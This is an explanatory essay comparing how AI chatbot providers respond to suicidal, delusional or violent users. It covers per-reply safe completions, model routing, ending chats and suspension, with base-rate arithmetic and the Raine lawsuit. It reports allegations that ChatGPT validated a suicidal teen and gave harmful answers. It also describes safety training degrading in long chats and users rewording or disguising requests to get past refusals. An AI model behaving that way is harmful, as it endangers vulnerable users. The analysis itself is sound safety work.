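# At what level to intervene when an AI conversation turns dangerous

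## The levels at which a provider can act, and how to compare them

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude every week. A small share of these users write about killing themselves, lose touch with reality, or describe hurting someone else. The company that runs the chatbot (the provider) can then intervene at several levels. It can change one reply, close one chat, lock one account, restrict a class of users such as minors, or change the model for everyone.

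An invented user makes the differences easier to see. Marek, who is 41, opens a chat at 7 p.m. to get help with a letter about his dismissal. By 9 p.m. he is writing that his former colleagues planned the dismissal together and are now watching his house. At 11:30 p.m. he writes that nobody would miss him and that his old manager will be sorry. He then asks a question about the medicines in his bathroom cabinet that pharmacists hear every day.

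The following interventions all leave the chat open. With a refusal, the model declines to answer the medicine question, but Marek can ask again in other words. A safe completion gives him the harmless part of an answer, such as how to store the medicines, and withholds whatever he could use to hurt himself. Redirection moves the reply from the medicines to Marek himself, asking how he is tonight and whether anyone is with him, and giving him a helpline number. If the provider switches models, a more cautious model writes the next reply, and Marek may not notice.

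Ending the chat stops Marek from writing in it. If he opens a new one, he gets a reset. Unless the provider carries something over, the model then receives the medicine question without the earlier turns. A suspension locks him out of his account for a time, and a ban locks him out for good. Either one also cuts him off from the letter, and neither stops him from using another company's chatbot. Referral brings in someone outside the provider: the police, a parent if he were a minor, or a trusted contact he had named in advance. Retraining changes the model itself, which does nothing for Marek that night but may matter a great deal to later users like him.

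### What the provider can see and change

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. An automatic check that reads only one turn would let through a question about medicines that looks ordinary on its own. A session, or chat, is one continuous conversation whose earlier turns the model can read, and those turns can make the same question look dangerous.

More context does not guarantee a better reply. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear suicide or self-harm risk, but in only 86% of its multi-turn scenarios. The multi-turn tests also marked down replies that pressed help on people too hard, so the gap does not isolate the effect of length. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes that effect more directly: ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first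 mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

An account holds a user's past chats and their dates, any earlier penalties, and sometimes the user's age. At this level, the provider can count incidents and take away access. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. If they find a bannable offence, the company may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

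A provider can also act on a class of users, restricting people because it knows or guesses that they belong to a group, even though it may have seen no danger in them individually. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it would withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limit applies even to accounts with no sign of violent intent. The company identifies teenagers partly with a system that estimates age from behaviour, so some adults are included by mistake and have to confirm their age.

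Providers base decisions about the model on test results and on rates across all traffic, and a change to the model affects every user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that one update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's own standard.

### Where the danger shows and where the provider acts

A provider can act at a different level from the one at which danger becomes visible. For example, a pattern spread over many chats does not necessarily require an account-level remedy, even though it looks like a problem with the account.

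*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the clearest example, a feature called safety summaries. A model trained for the purpose writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. When the same person later asks something that would look harmless on its own, ChatGPT can draw on the notes and answer more carefully. The provider therefore observes across chats and acts on a single turn. If Marek started a new chat at midnight, he would keep his account and his letter, and the medicine question would still get a cautious answer.

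In OpenAI's tests across separate chats, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within one long chat, related updates improved safe responses by 50% and 16%, respectively. The company built these tests to resemble high-risk conversations. They measure how often the model gave the intended reply, but they don't measure whether anyone came to less harm.

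Anthropic's crisis banner is milder still. A classifier (an automatic system that labels messages or accounts as risky or not) scans the conversation, and if it finds signs of suicidal thinking, a banner with helpline details appears while the chat continues. By contrast, one explicit plan to kill somebody, in a single chat, can be enough for a ban and a call to the police. A middle option is to count incidents before acting on the account. Under the rules that Constantin reported, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several chats have ended this way.

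Sometimes a provider fails because it isn't monitoring for the right problem. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that while ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress, so a better suspension policy would not have helped those users.

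### The tests

There are six tests for comparing the remedies. One of them, proportionality, is about how much a remedy takes away relative to the danger, and how many harmless people lose the same thing. A refusal denies Marek one answer, whereas a ban stops him from using the service at all, even for harmless purposes.

Harm to vulnerable users needs a separate test because a remedy may do the most harm to the people it is meant to protect. Anthropic's clinical reasoning in its suicide-risk protocol is that reducing isolation and making sure people feel heard are critical to stabilising someone in a crisis. Locking that person out of the conversation neither reduces their isolation nor helps them feel heard.

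Evasion means getting around a remedy on the same service, with a new chat or a second account. Some remedies do little to prevent it. Anthropic explains that when Claude ends a conversation, the user can immediately start another or edit an earlier message to open a new branch of the old one. Displacement means moving to another company's service, where the first provider can no longer observe the person at all.

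Remedies differ in how reversible they are and how quickly they work. A provider can lift a suspension within minutes of an appeal, but it cannot undo a night the user has already spent without access, and nobody can undo a police visit. Automatic remedies work within seconds, while those that need a human reader have to wait for the review queue. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

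The last test is how much evidence an intervention requires, which should increase with its severity. OpenAI's stated practice roughly fits this. The model can change its tone based on its own reading of the chat, but OpenAI bans users only after trained staff assess the case, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

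### A rule for when to act

A little arithmetic ties several of these tests together. Let p be the chance that a flagged person really is in danger, or dangerous. Let h be the net good that the remedy does if so, and c the harm that it does if not. Acting then brings an average gain of p × h and an average loss of (1 − p) × c, and the provider should act if

p × h > (1 − p) × c.

Solving for p gives a threshold:

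p > c / (c + h).

If a mistaken intervention does as much harm as a correct one does good, the provider needs to be more than 50% sure that the conversation is dangerous before intervening. If the good is nine times the harm, it needs to be more than 10% sure. These thresholds compare one remedy with doing nothing. To choose among several, the provider would calculate p × h − (1 − p) × c for each and choose the remedy with the highest result, where p is the probability that the conversation is dangerous, h is the good the remedy does if it is, and c is the harm it does if it isn't.

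The threshold should therefore depend on the remedy rather than the danger. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) set a very low one, counting a whole conversation as risky if even one annotator saw actionable risk in any turn, on the grounds that a missed case can do much more harm than a false alarm. That is sensible where an alarm leads to a more careful reply, but it would be a poor rule for locking accounts.

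The harder problem is that h can be negative. Marek's messages at half past eleven could mean that he is suicidal or that he is planning to attack his manager. If he is suicidal and the chatbot has been answering him well, a suspension harms him by leaving him alone with his thoughts. The left side of the inequality then falls below zero, the threshold formula no longer applies, and no degree of certainty justifies the suspension. Even a perfect detector would not help, because the suspension would harm the people who were correctly flagged. If Marek is instead using the chatbot to plan an attack on his manager, the same suspension may have a large positive h, provided he does not continue elsewhere.

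Survey evidence is also mixed. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems. They turned to chatbots mostly because they feared burdening the people around them, being judged by them or setting off consequences they could not control, and less because care was out of reach. People across the sample reported benefits, but those who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more replies that facilitated harm, more reliance on the chatbot and more destabilising experiences. Cutting such a person off might remove a source of comfort or a source of harm. The fear of uncontrollable consequences also suggests that people who expect to be referred may stop disclosing anything.

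### Why most flags can be wrong

The remaining quantity, p, depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the danger is among all users, flagged or not. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put these groups at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

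A hypothetical detector has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the people who show the signs) and 99% specificity (it passes 99% of those who do not). Applied to one week of users, it would produce the following results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shows signs of suicidal planning (1.2 million) | 1.08 million | 0.12 million |
| Does not (798.8 million) | about 8 million | about 790.8 million |

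Of roughly 9 million flags, about 12% are correct and the other 88% are false positives. Even a detector that works as intended produces this result, because there are so many people without the signs that 1% of them outnumber everyone who has them. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

When 12% of flags are right, there are about 7.4 wrong flags for each right one, so a remedy is worth applying to everyone flagged only if h, the good it does when needed, is more than 7.4 times c, the harm it does when not needed. A helpline message can meet this condition. An unneeded message causes a moment's irritation, counted here as 1 unit of harm. If a needed one does 50 units of good, the message is worth showing as long as more than 1/51 of flags, or about 2%, are right. Platformer notes that people can easily ignore such messages,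 so 50 may be too high, but even at 10 units the threshold is 9%, which is still below 12%.

If a wrongful suspension does 20 units of harm and a rightful one does 10 units of good, the provider would need to be 67% sure that a suspension was right before imposing it. If even rightful suspensions do more harm than good, the provider should not suspend anyone, however sure it is. The suspension policy would lock out 8 million harmless users in a single week, about one in every hundred.

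Published detectors look better than this, partly because of the data their developers tested them on. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a suicide filter with 96.7% sensitivity and 97.8% specificity, and 87.5% of its flags were correct. But its error counts imply that about one in seven test messages concerned suicide. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.15%, about 6% of flags would be correct. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) warns that the proportions in its own sample of crisis forum posts cannot predict how precise a deployed system would be.

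*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company that employs most of the team, and found suicidal or self-injury content in six. An automatic judge flagged those six and five others, so about 55% of its flags were right at a base rate of 1%. At a base rate of 0.15%, with the same error rates, only about 15% would be right. Both percentages are uncertain because six cases are few (the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%), and the 0.15% is a share of weekly users rather than of conversations. The team considered the false alarms acceptable because clinicians would review the flags, which is another argument based on the remedy.

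The base rate also depends on the unit. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages. At that rate, only about 4% of the messages the invented detector flagged would show such signs. If its errors were independent, someone who sent 50 harmless messages in a week would have about a 40% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, which is a reason not to base account penalties only on the number of flagged messages.

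No later source updates the 0.15% figure. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users above 900 million, which would mean about 1.35 million people if the share held, but it gives no new share. Independent estimates mostly measure something broader. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and settled on 27%. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, suggest that such figures differ because they rest on different definitions. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, they recommend counting crisis conversations, clinical help-seeking and broad emotional use separately. OpenAI warned that its own estimates might change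 materially. Doubling the share to 0.3% would make about 21% of the invented detector's flags right, and halving it would make about 6% right, both far below what a suspension would need.

A provider can raise p before it acts by using a stricter cutoff. The detector might then catch only half of the people at risk but wrongly flag just one harmless user in 10,000. It would flag 600,000 people rightly and 80,000 wrongly, so 88% of flags would be right, but it would miss another 600,000 people at risk. A provider can use the same classifier with a loose cutoff for helpline messages and a strict one for anything that takes away access. Human review also raises p, but it is impractical for 9 million flags a week, which would occupy about 19,000 full-time reviewers at five minutes per flag.

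The numbers are probably much worse for violence. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates do not cover it, so suppose that one user in a million, or 800 people, is planning an attack. The invented detector finds 720 of them and still flags 8 million other users, so about one flag in 11,000 is right. The stakes for victims could justify replying more carefully to all 8 million, but hardly justify reporting any of them to the police before a person has read the chat. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made over 200 police referrals. It has published no breakdown of them by outcome, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot work out how many were right.

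## Changing a single reply: refusals, partial answers and model switching in ChatGPT

A chatbot can show a helpline message on weak evidence of distress, because an unneeded one does little harm. Most of OpenAI's safeguards for people in distress work on one reply at a time. Some act before the model writes the reply, others during or after.

A router chooses which model will write each reply. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that signs of acute distress would soon send a conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI was testing the routing by late September 2025. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system routes message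 by message and switches models only temporarily. In Marek's case, the more careful model might answer at 11:30 p.m., and the usual one might return when he goes back to his letter.

The chosen model then writes its reply, and its training matters most at this stage. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help. When someone expresses suicidal intent, the model refers them to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom or an online directory of helplines elsewhere. The model writes this referral itself as part of its answer, whereas Anthropic's crisis banner depends on a separate classifier.

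After the model writes a reply, other classifiers check it and block it if it breaks the rules. Blocking is stricter for minors and logged-out users. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that some replies that should have been blocked were not, usually because the classifier rated the content as less serious than it was.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

For years OpenAI trained its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an earlier reasoning model, two versions of a question about igniting fireworks material. The model fully answered the dry, technical version but refused the blunter one in a single line, although both asked for the same information. A user can therefore get around such a model by making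 a request sound harmless.

Safe completion bases the safety judgement on the model's output instead of the user's intent. In the first of two training stages, the researchers give a reasoning model a prompt and the written safety policy for that subject. The model reasons through the policy and gives one of three responses: a full answer, a safe completion that stays general, or a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. A second model filters out the unsafe examples. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompts and train a new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to reason about the rules without being shown them.

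In the second stage the model writes many answers and receives a score for each. One grader rates safety from 0 to 1, another rates helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Some invented scores show why the team multiplied helpfulness by safety. A complete but dangerous answer gets 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Adding the scores would have given the dangerous answer 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, which would have steered the model only weakly toward the refusal.

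Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal or an alternative that serves the person's wellbeing. This matters when a user asks about suicide methods, because a good reply may give them nothing they asked for and still help them a lot.

The policy for wrongdoing has one hard rule about intent, which is that the model should politely disengage if a user clearly says they want to hurt someone, even if it could otherwise answer the request in general terms. OpenAI trains the model to do nearly the opposite with suicidal users. It should stay in the conversation, sound warm and point them to help. Marek's remark that his old manager "will be sorry" could fall under either rule. If the model treats it as a threat, it would withdraw from a man who may be thinking of killing himself.

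Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two comparisons. The first was a controlled comparison between two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The second compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, with o3, which had refusal training, though these two models also differ in many other ways. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, collected four answers to each from every model, and had a reasoning model grade the answers.

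GPT-5 Thinking was safe more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and by 10 on openly malicious ones. The controlled pair differed less. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on the rest, with a small drop on malicious requests about wrongdoing. Both it and GPT-5 Thinking made less harmful mistakes than the models they were compared with. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

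Safe answers to malicious prompts also became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled comparison. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. But human reviewers who had never seen OpenAI's policy found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

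The evidence is weaker for the dangers that concern someone like Marek. The 9,000 prompts covered wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data, and the human reviewers saw only prompts about illicit behaviour. The paper does not list suicide or self-harm among its test topics, although OpenAI says its later work on suicidal users builds on the method.

For self-harm, the closest evidence is a set of tests that OpenAI published in October 2025. On 630 difficult examples, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the newest GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. On an automated test of more than 1,000 conversations, the new model scored 91% and the previous GPT-5 scored 77%. These tests compare whole models, so they don't show how much safe completion contributed. The clinicians agreed with one another about which replies were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, which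 limits the precision of any such score.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September, and by the end he was talking to it for hours a day. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the case became the best-known test of safeguards that act on one reply at a time.

According to Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025), OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image their son sent. They allege that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number flagged each week allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 in April 2025. A photograph he sent shortly before his death allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of messages that made its meaning plain. The family says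 OpenAI never stopped a conversation, even though ChatGPT already cut off requests for copyrighted text.

They also allege that the replies themselves were dangerous. They say ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources but still answered the harmful question, and that it discouraged their son from leaving a sign that his family might have found. They blame this partly on OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. In their reading, the rules required the model to refuse self-harm requests but also to assume good intentions and not to ask users what they meant.

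OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company said in its November 2025 answer to the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used the product. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) cites a further passage in which OpenAI says Raine told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

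OpenAI also argues that Raine broke its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else. OpenAI says the complaint quotes the chats selectively. It gave the full transcripts to the court under seal, as PC Gamer notes, so outsiders cannot check either version.

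The two sides' figures are compatible, because ChatGPT could have urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and also given him harmful answers, sometimes in the same reply. If he did disguise his intentions, the harmful answers would reflect the weakness in refusal training that Yuan and colleagues describe, where the model's response depends on how a question sounds. Disguise would explain much less about the 23 messages that allegedly scored above 90%.

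The case is still pending. The family has filed a *First Amended Complaint*, and *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the suit with others against OpenAI. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the number of joined lawsuits had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to the strict standards of product liability, or a service, as the company argues.

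The newest of these suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If this is true, the pattern continued after OpenAI's first changes, which were to introduce routing and update its default model.

### When the same remedy fires a hundred times

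A safeguard that works one reply at a time has to succeed every time. If a model handles 99% of dangerous requests correctly and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad answer over 100 such requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 95% reliability, the chance is above 99%. Real errors are not independent. The true risk may be lower because a model refuses one kind of request every time, or higher because a determined user keeps rewording a request until something works.

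Repeating the same advice also becomes less useful. Someone who has ignored a helpline number 99 times is unlikely to call it after the hundredth. If Raine had already told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people, telling him to "talk to someone you trust" could do little more to help. Meanwhile, each new alarm raises p, the probability that the danger is real in the rule for when to act. The provider therefore has a growing reason to try something else.

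A simple count of flags is still a poor trigger. According to the complaint, Raine and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. If half were his, he was writing nearly 2,300 a week. Even if all of those were harmless, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag about 23 of them, which is roughly the weekly number the family reports for April. Some of the rise in flags since December could also be because he was writing more.

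The high-confidence flags are much better evidence. Suppose that one harmless message in 10,000 scores above 90%. Even if Raine had written at his peak rate for all 19 weeks from the start of December until his death, about four of his messages would have scored that high by mistake, whereas his family counts 23. But mistakes cluster in some people, since a novelist working on a suicide scene might set off the detector every day. A count like this therefore justifies having a trained person read the chat, and what they read can justify further action.

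In August 2025, OpenAI described human review only for conversations in which users were planning to hurt others. For suicidal users, it described supportive replies, helplines and blocked outputs, and said it was still exploring ways to involve a trusted contact. A suicidal user's messages could therefore be flagged hundreds of times without a person reviewing them.

A ban would have filled this gap badly, because it ends the conversation and puts nothing in its place. Telling a parent is more plausible, since the user was 16 and, according to the family, ChatGPT had stored that age in its memory. A week after the suit, OpenAI announced that parents who link their account to their teenager's would get a notification when the system detects acute distress. Adults had no equivalent at that point.

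### Long chats and the repair of May 2026

On the day the Raines filed their suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges. The company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It did not say how long a chat must be for this to happen, or how often it does. People who talk to the chatbot for hours are the most exposed to this problem, and some of them talk that long because they are in trouble.

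By October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. It had tested them on requests for self-harm instructions, in scenarios built from the real situations where a model was most likely to fail. The company did not explain whether the 95% refers to single replies or whole conversations. If it refers to single replies, and one in 20 fails independently of the others, a conversation with 20 dangerous requests has a 64% chance of at least one failure.

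A model can also fail by missing what a request means, as it might with Marek's question about his medicines. In May 2026, OpenAI described two changes aimed at this problem. It trained the model to let warning signs from earlier in a chat change how it reads a later request. It also introduced the safety summaries, which carry such signs into a new chat. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long the model should consider it.

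ChatGPT's ordinary memory could already carry information from one chat to the next. The Raines allege that it had recorded their son's age and his remark that the chatbot was his "primary lifeline", and that the system used such details to keep him engaged. The new summaries carry information forward only for safety.

OpenAI reported how much more often the model gave the intended safe response, but not how often it had done so before. The gains still limit how high the earlier rate could have been, because the later rate cannot exceed 100%. A rate that rose by half, for example, must have started at or below 67%.

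| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible earlier rate, if the gain is relative | Highest possible earlier rate, if the gain is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chat, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long chat, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Across chats, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Across chats, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

On either reading, the older model failed in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests. (If OpenAI instead meant that failures fell by 50%, the figure doesn't limit how well the older model could have done.) This is consistent with the 95% from October because the two tests used different conversations. Users in the October test asked for instructions, while in the May test the danger became clear only gradually. A high score on explicit requests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will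 respond to someone who never states what they are planning.

The company did not report how many test conversations there were or how often the updated model was too cautious with harmless users in similar-looking chats. It did compare ordinary conversations with and without the summaries and found no meaningful preference among users. That is reassuring for most people, but it does not cover those whose harmless chats resemble dangerous ones, such as nurses, crime writers, or people who were suicidal last month and now have a routine question about their prescription.

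OpenAI also graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some summaries therefore contained errors, and a wrong note about someone's state of mind could affect later chats until it expires. The damage is small when the note affects a single reply, perhaps leading to an unneeded question about how the user is feeling, but the same note would be a weak basis for suspending an account.

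The summaries also make evasion harder, because opening a new chat no longer hides what came before, though they probably do little against a second account. They still change only the next reply. If they had existed in early 2025, the model might have recognised what Raine was asking each time, but nobody else would have been alerted.

### Cold refusals, silent switching and privacy

A person who has just admitted to wanting to die may take a refusal as rejection. In the fireworks example, o3 refused with a single sentence of apology, which would be a terrible answer to Marek. People who turn to a chatbot because they fear being judged, as many did in the survey *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, may feel judged by a refusal and stop talking.

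OpenAI says its models no longer refuse in this way. It published a sample answer to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests breathing and grounding exercises, names people he could contact and keeps the conversation going by asking what frightens him most. The answer is long, with three separate lists, and a panicking reader may not get to the end. Outside OpenAI, *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious route to a similar result by keeping the refusal and adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

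It is still unclear whether such replies help. Clinicians graded OpenAI's mental health answers, and reviewers in the safe-completion study compared answers written for other people. These ratings cannot show whether someone in a crisis experiences a redirection as care or as a brush-off, or whether they call the number. The effect could also change with repetition, since a warm referral that comforts someone at first may sound scripted by the tenth time.

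The Raine complaint makes the opposite criticism, that ChatGPT was too warm, validated the boy's darkest thoughts and invited him to keep talking when it should have stopped. OpenAI could answer both criticisms with replies that are kind to the person and firm about the request, and its sample answer is an attempt at this. But tone alone would not have settled the Raines' complaint, because they also object that nothing happened outside the chat.

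In September 2025 many users also objected that ChatGPT was routing them away from GPT-4o in the middle of emotional conversations without telling them. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* reported that the model could change without the person noticing, and that OpenAI had not made clear how sensitive a subject had to be to trigger the switch. Some users were so attached to the older model that they spoke of having lost a partner when GPT-5 arrived. For them, a sudden change of tone at a painful moment may itself do harm.

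Turley replied, in the statement that Willison reproduced, that each switch is temporary and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. Naming the model on request helps only people who already suspect a switch. An automatic notice would be more honest, but at the wrong moment it could tell a frightened person that the system has classified them as a risk. It would also show anyone trying to get round the safeguard which words set it off. OpenAI could avoid most of these problems by explaining the practice in advance, in the settings, and publishing roughly what triggers it. The case for overriding the user's choice of model is stronger, because if people could opt out of routing, those most attached to the older model would probably be the first to do so.

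Privacy partly favours acting on single replies. An answer can be changed automatically without anyone else learning the user's secrets, whereas a review team, a parent or the police would have to learn them. This benefits most people who mention suicidal thoughts and are in no immediate danger, and it may be why they speak openly at all.

Safety summaries weaken that advantage, because OpenAI now keeps notes about users in crisis. It has not said how long it stores them, or whether users can read, correct or object to them. Someone whose note wrongly records a suicidal plan may therefore get guarded answers for weeks without learning why.

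## Ending the chat: opposite rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

When careful replies do not change the course of a conversation, the provider can end the chat. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow this, but their rules conflict in the most dangerous cases. Anthropic tells Claude to keep talking to a person who may be about to hurt someone, while OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone is fixating on violence.

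### When Claude may end a chat

Claude gained the ability to end chats in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), it may use this ability only in extreme cases, when a user keeps sending harmful requests or abuse. Claude must first decline and try several times to steer the conversation somewhere productive. If those attempts fail and there is no hope of a useful exchange, it may end the chat. It may also end a chat if the user asks it to.

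The user can then no longer send messages in that chat, but their other chats are unaffected, and they can start a new one or branch off by editing an earlier message. Anthropic kept the branching option so that people would not lose long conversations that mattered to them.

The one exception is that Anthropic directs Claude not to close a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or other people. Even if Marek had spent the whole evening insulting Claude, Claude should stay in the conversation when he writes at 11:30 p.m. that nobody would miss him.

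Anthropic developed the feature mainly to protect the model. It came out of research on AI welfare, the question of whether an AI system could have interests that people ought to respect. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status and describes the feature as a precaution with little downside in case it does. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company studied the preferences the model reported and those it showed in its behaviour. The model showed a strong preference for avoiding harmful tasks, and what Anthropic calls apparent distress when real users pursued them. When it could leave simulated conversations, it tended to leave the harmful ones. These reactions appeared mostly when users persisted after repeated refusals, which fits the requirement that Claude try several times before it gives up.

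The feature now also enforces a rule for users. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced changes, effective 12 November, that address abusive behaviour toward the company's models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) explains that the new rule prohibits only extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, and still allows ordinary frustration and dark fiction. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by closing the chat and that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users.

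It is not entirely clear which models can close chats today. The 2025 announcement named only Opus 4 and 4.1, in Anthropic's consumer chat apps. Both models are now old, since Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude may end extreme conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, without specifying which models, so newer ones can probably do so too.

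Claude's ability to end a chat does little to protect people, because Anthropic deliberately made it easy for users to continue in another chat. That choice is reasonable for a feature meant to let the model leave a bad exchange with little disruption to the user, but the feature shouldn't count as a safeguard against violence or self-harm.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI designed its rule to protect people whom the user might attack. According to Bot Mutiny, the company announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT "will be able to automatically end the chat" when a conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If ChatGPT ends several chats this way, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the rule covers all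 users, although other parts of the announcement concern only teenagers. OpenAI is developing this feature with experts in mental health and violence prevention, as one of several automated ways to intervene earlier.

OpenAI has announced the rule without defining much of it. It has not said which warning signs count, how many endings lead to a pause or how long a pause lasts, and it has given no error rates. It says it is still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably and determine when and how to intervene".

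Constantin reported at the end of October that the safeguards would start rolling out within a few weeks. By early December, no news outlet seemed to have reported that ChatGPT had begun ending chats under the rule. The first figures may come in OpenAI's Community Safety Report, which is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026.

Error rates matter a lot here because so much talk of violence is harmless. In April 2026, OpenAI listed fictional, historical, political and personal reasons for raising the subject. Suppose that one weekly user in 10,000, or 80,000 of 800 million, is fixating on violence. The detector from the suicide example, with its 1% false alarm rate, would flag 72,000 people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the chats it ended would involve someone fixating on violence. With the stricter cutoff from that example, it would flag about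 40,000 people correctly and about 80,000 wrongly.

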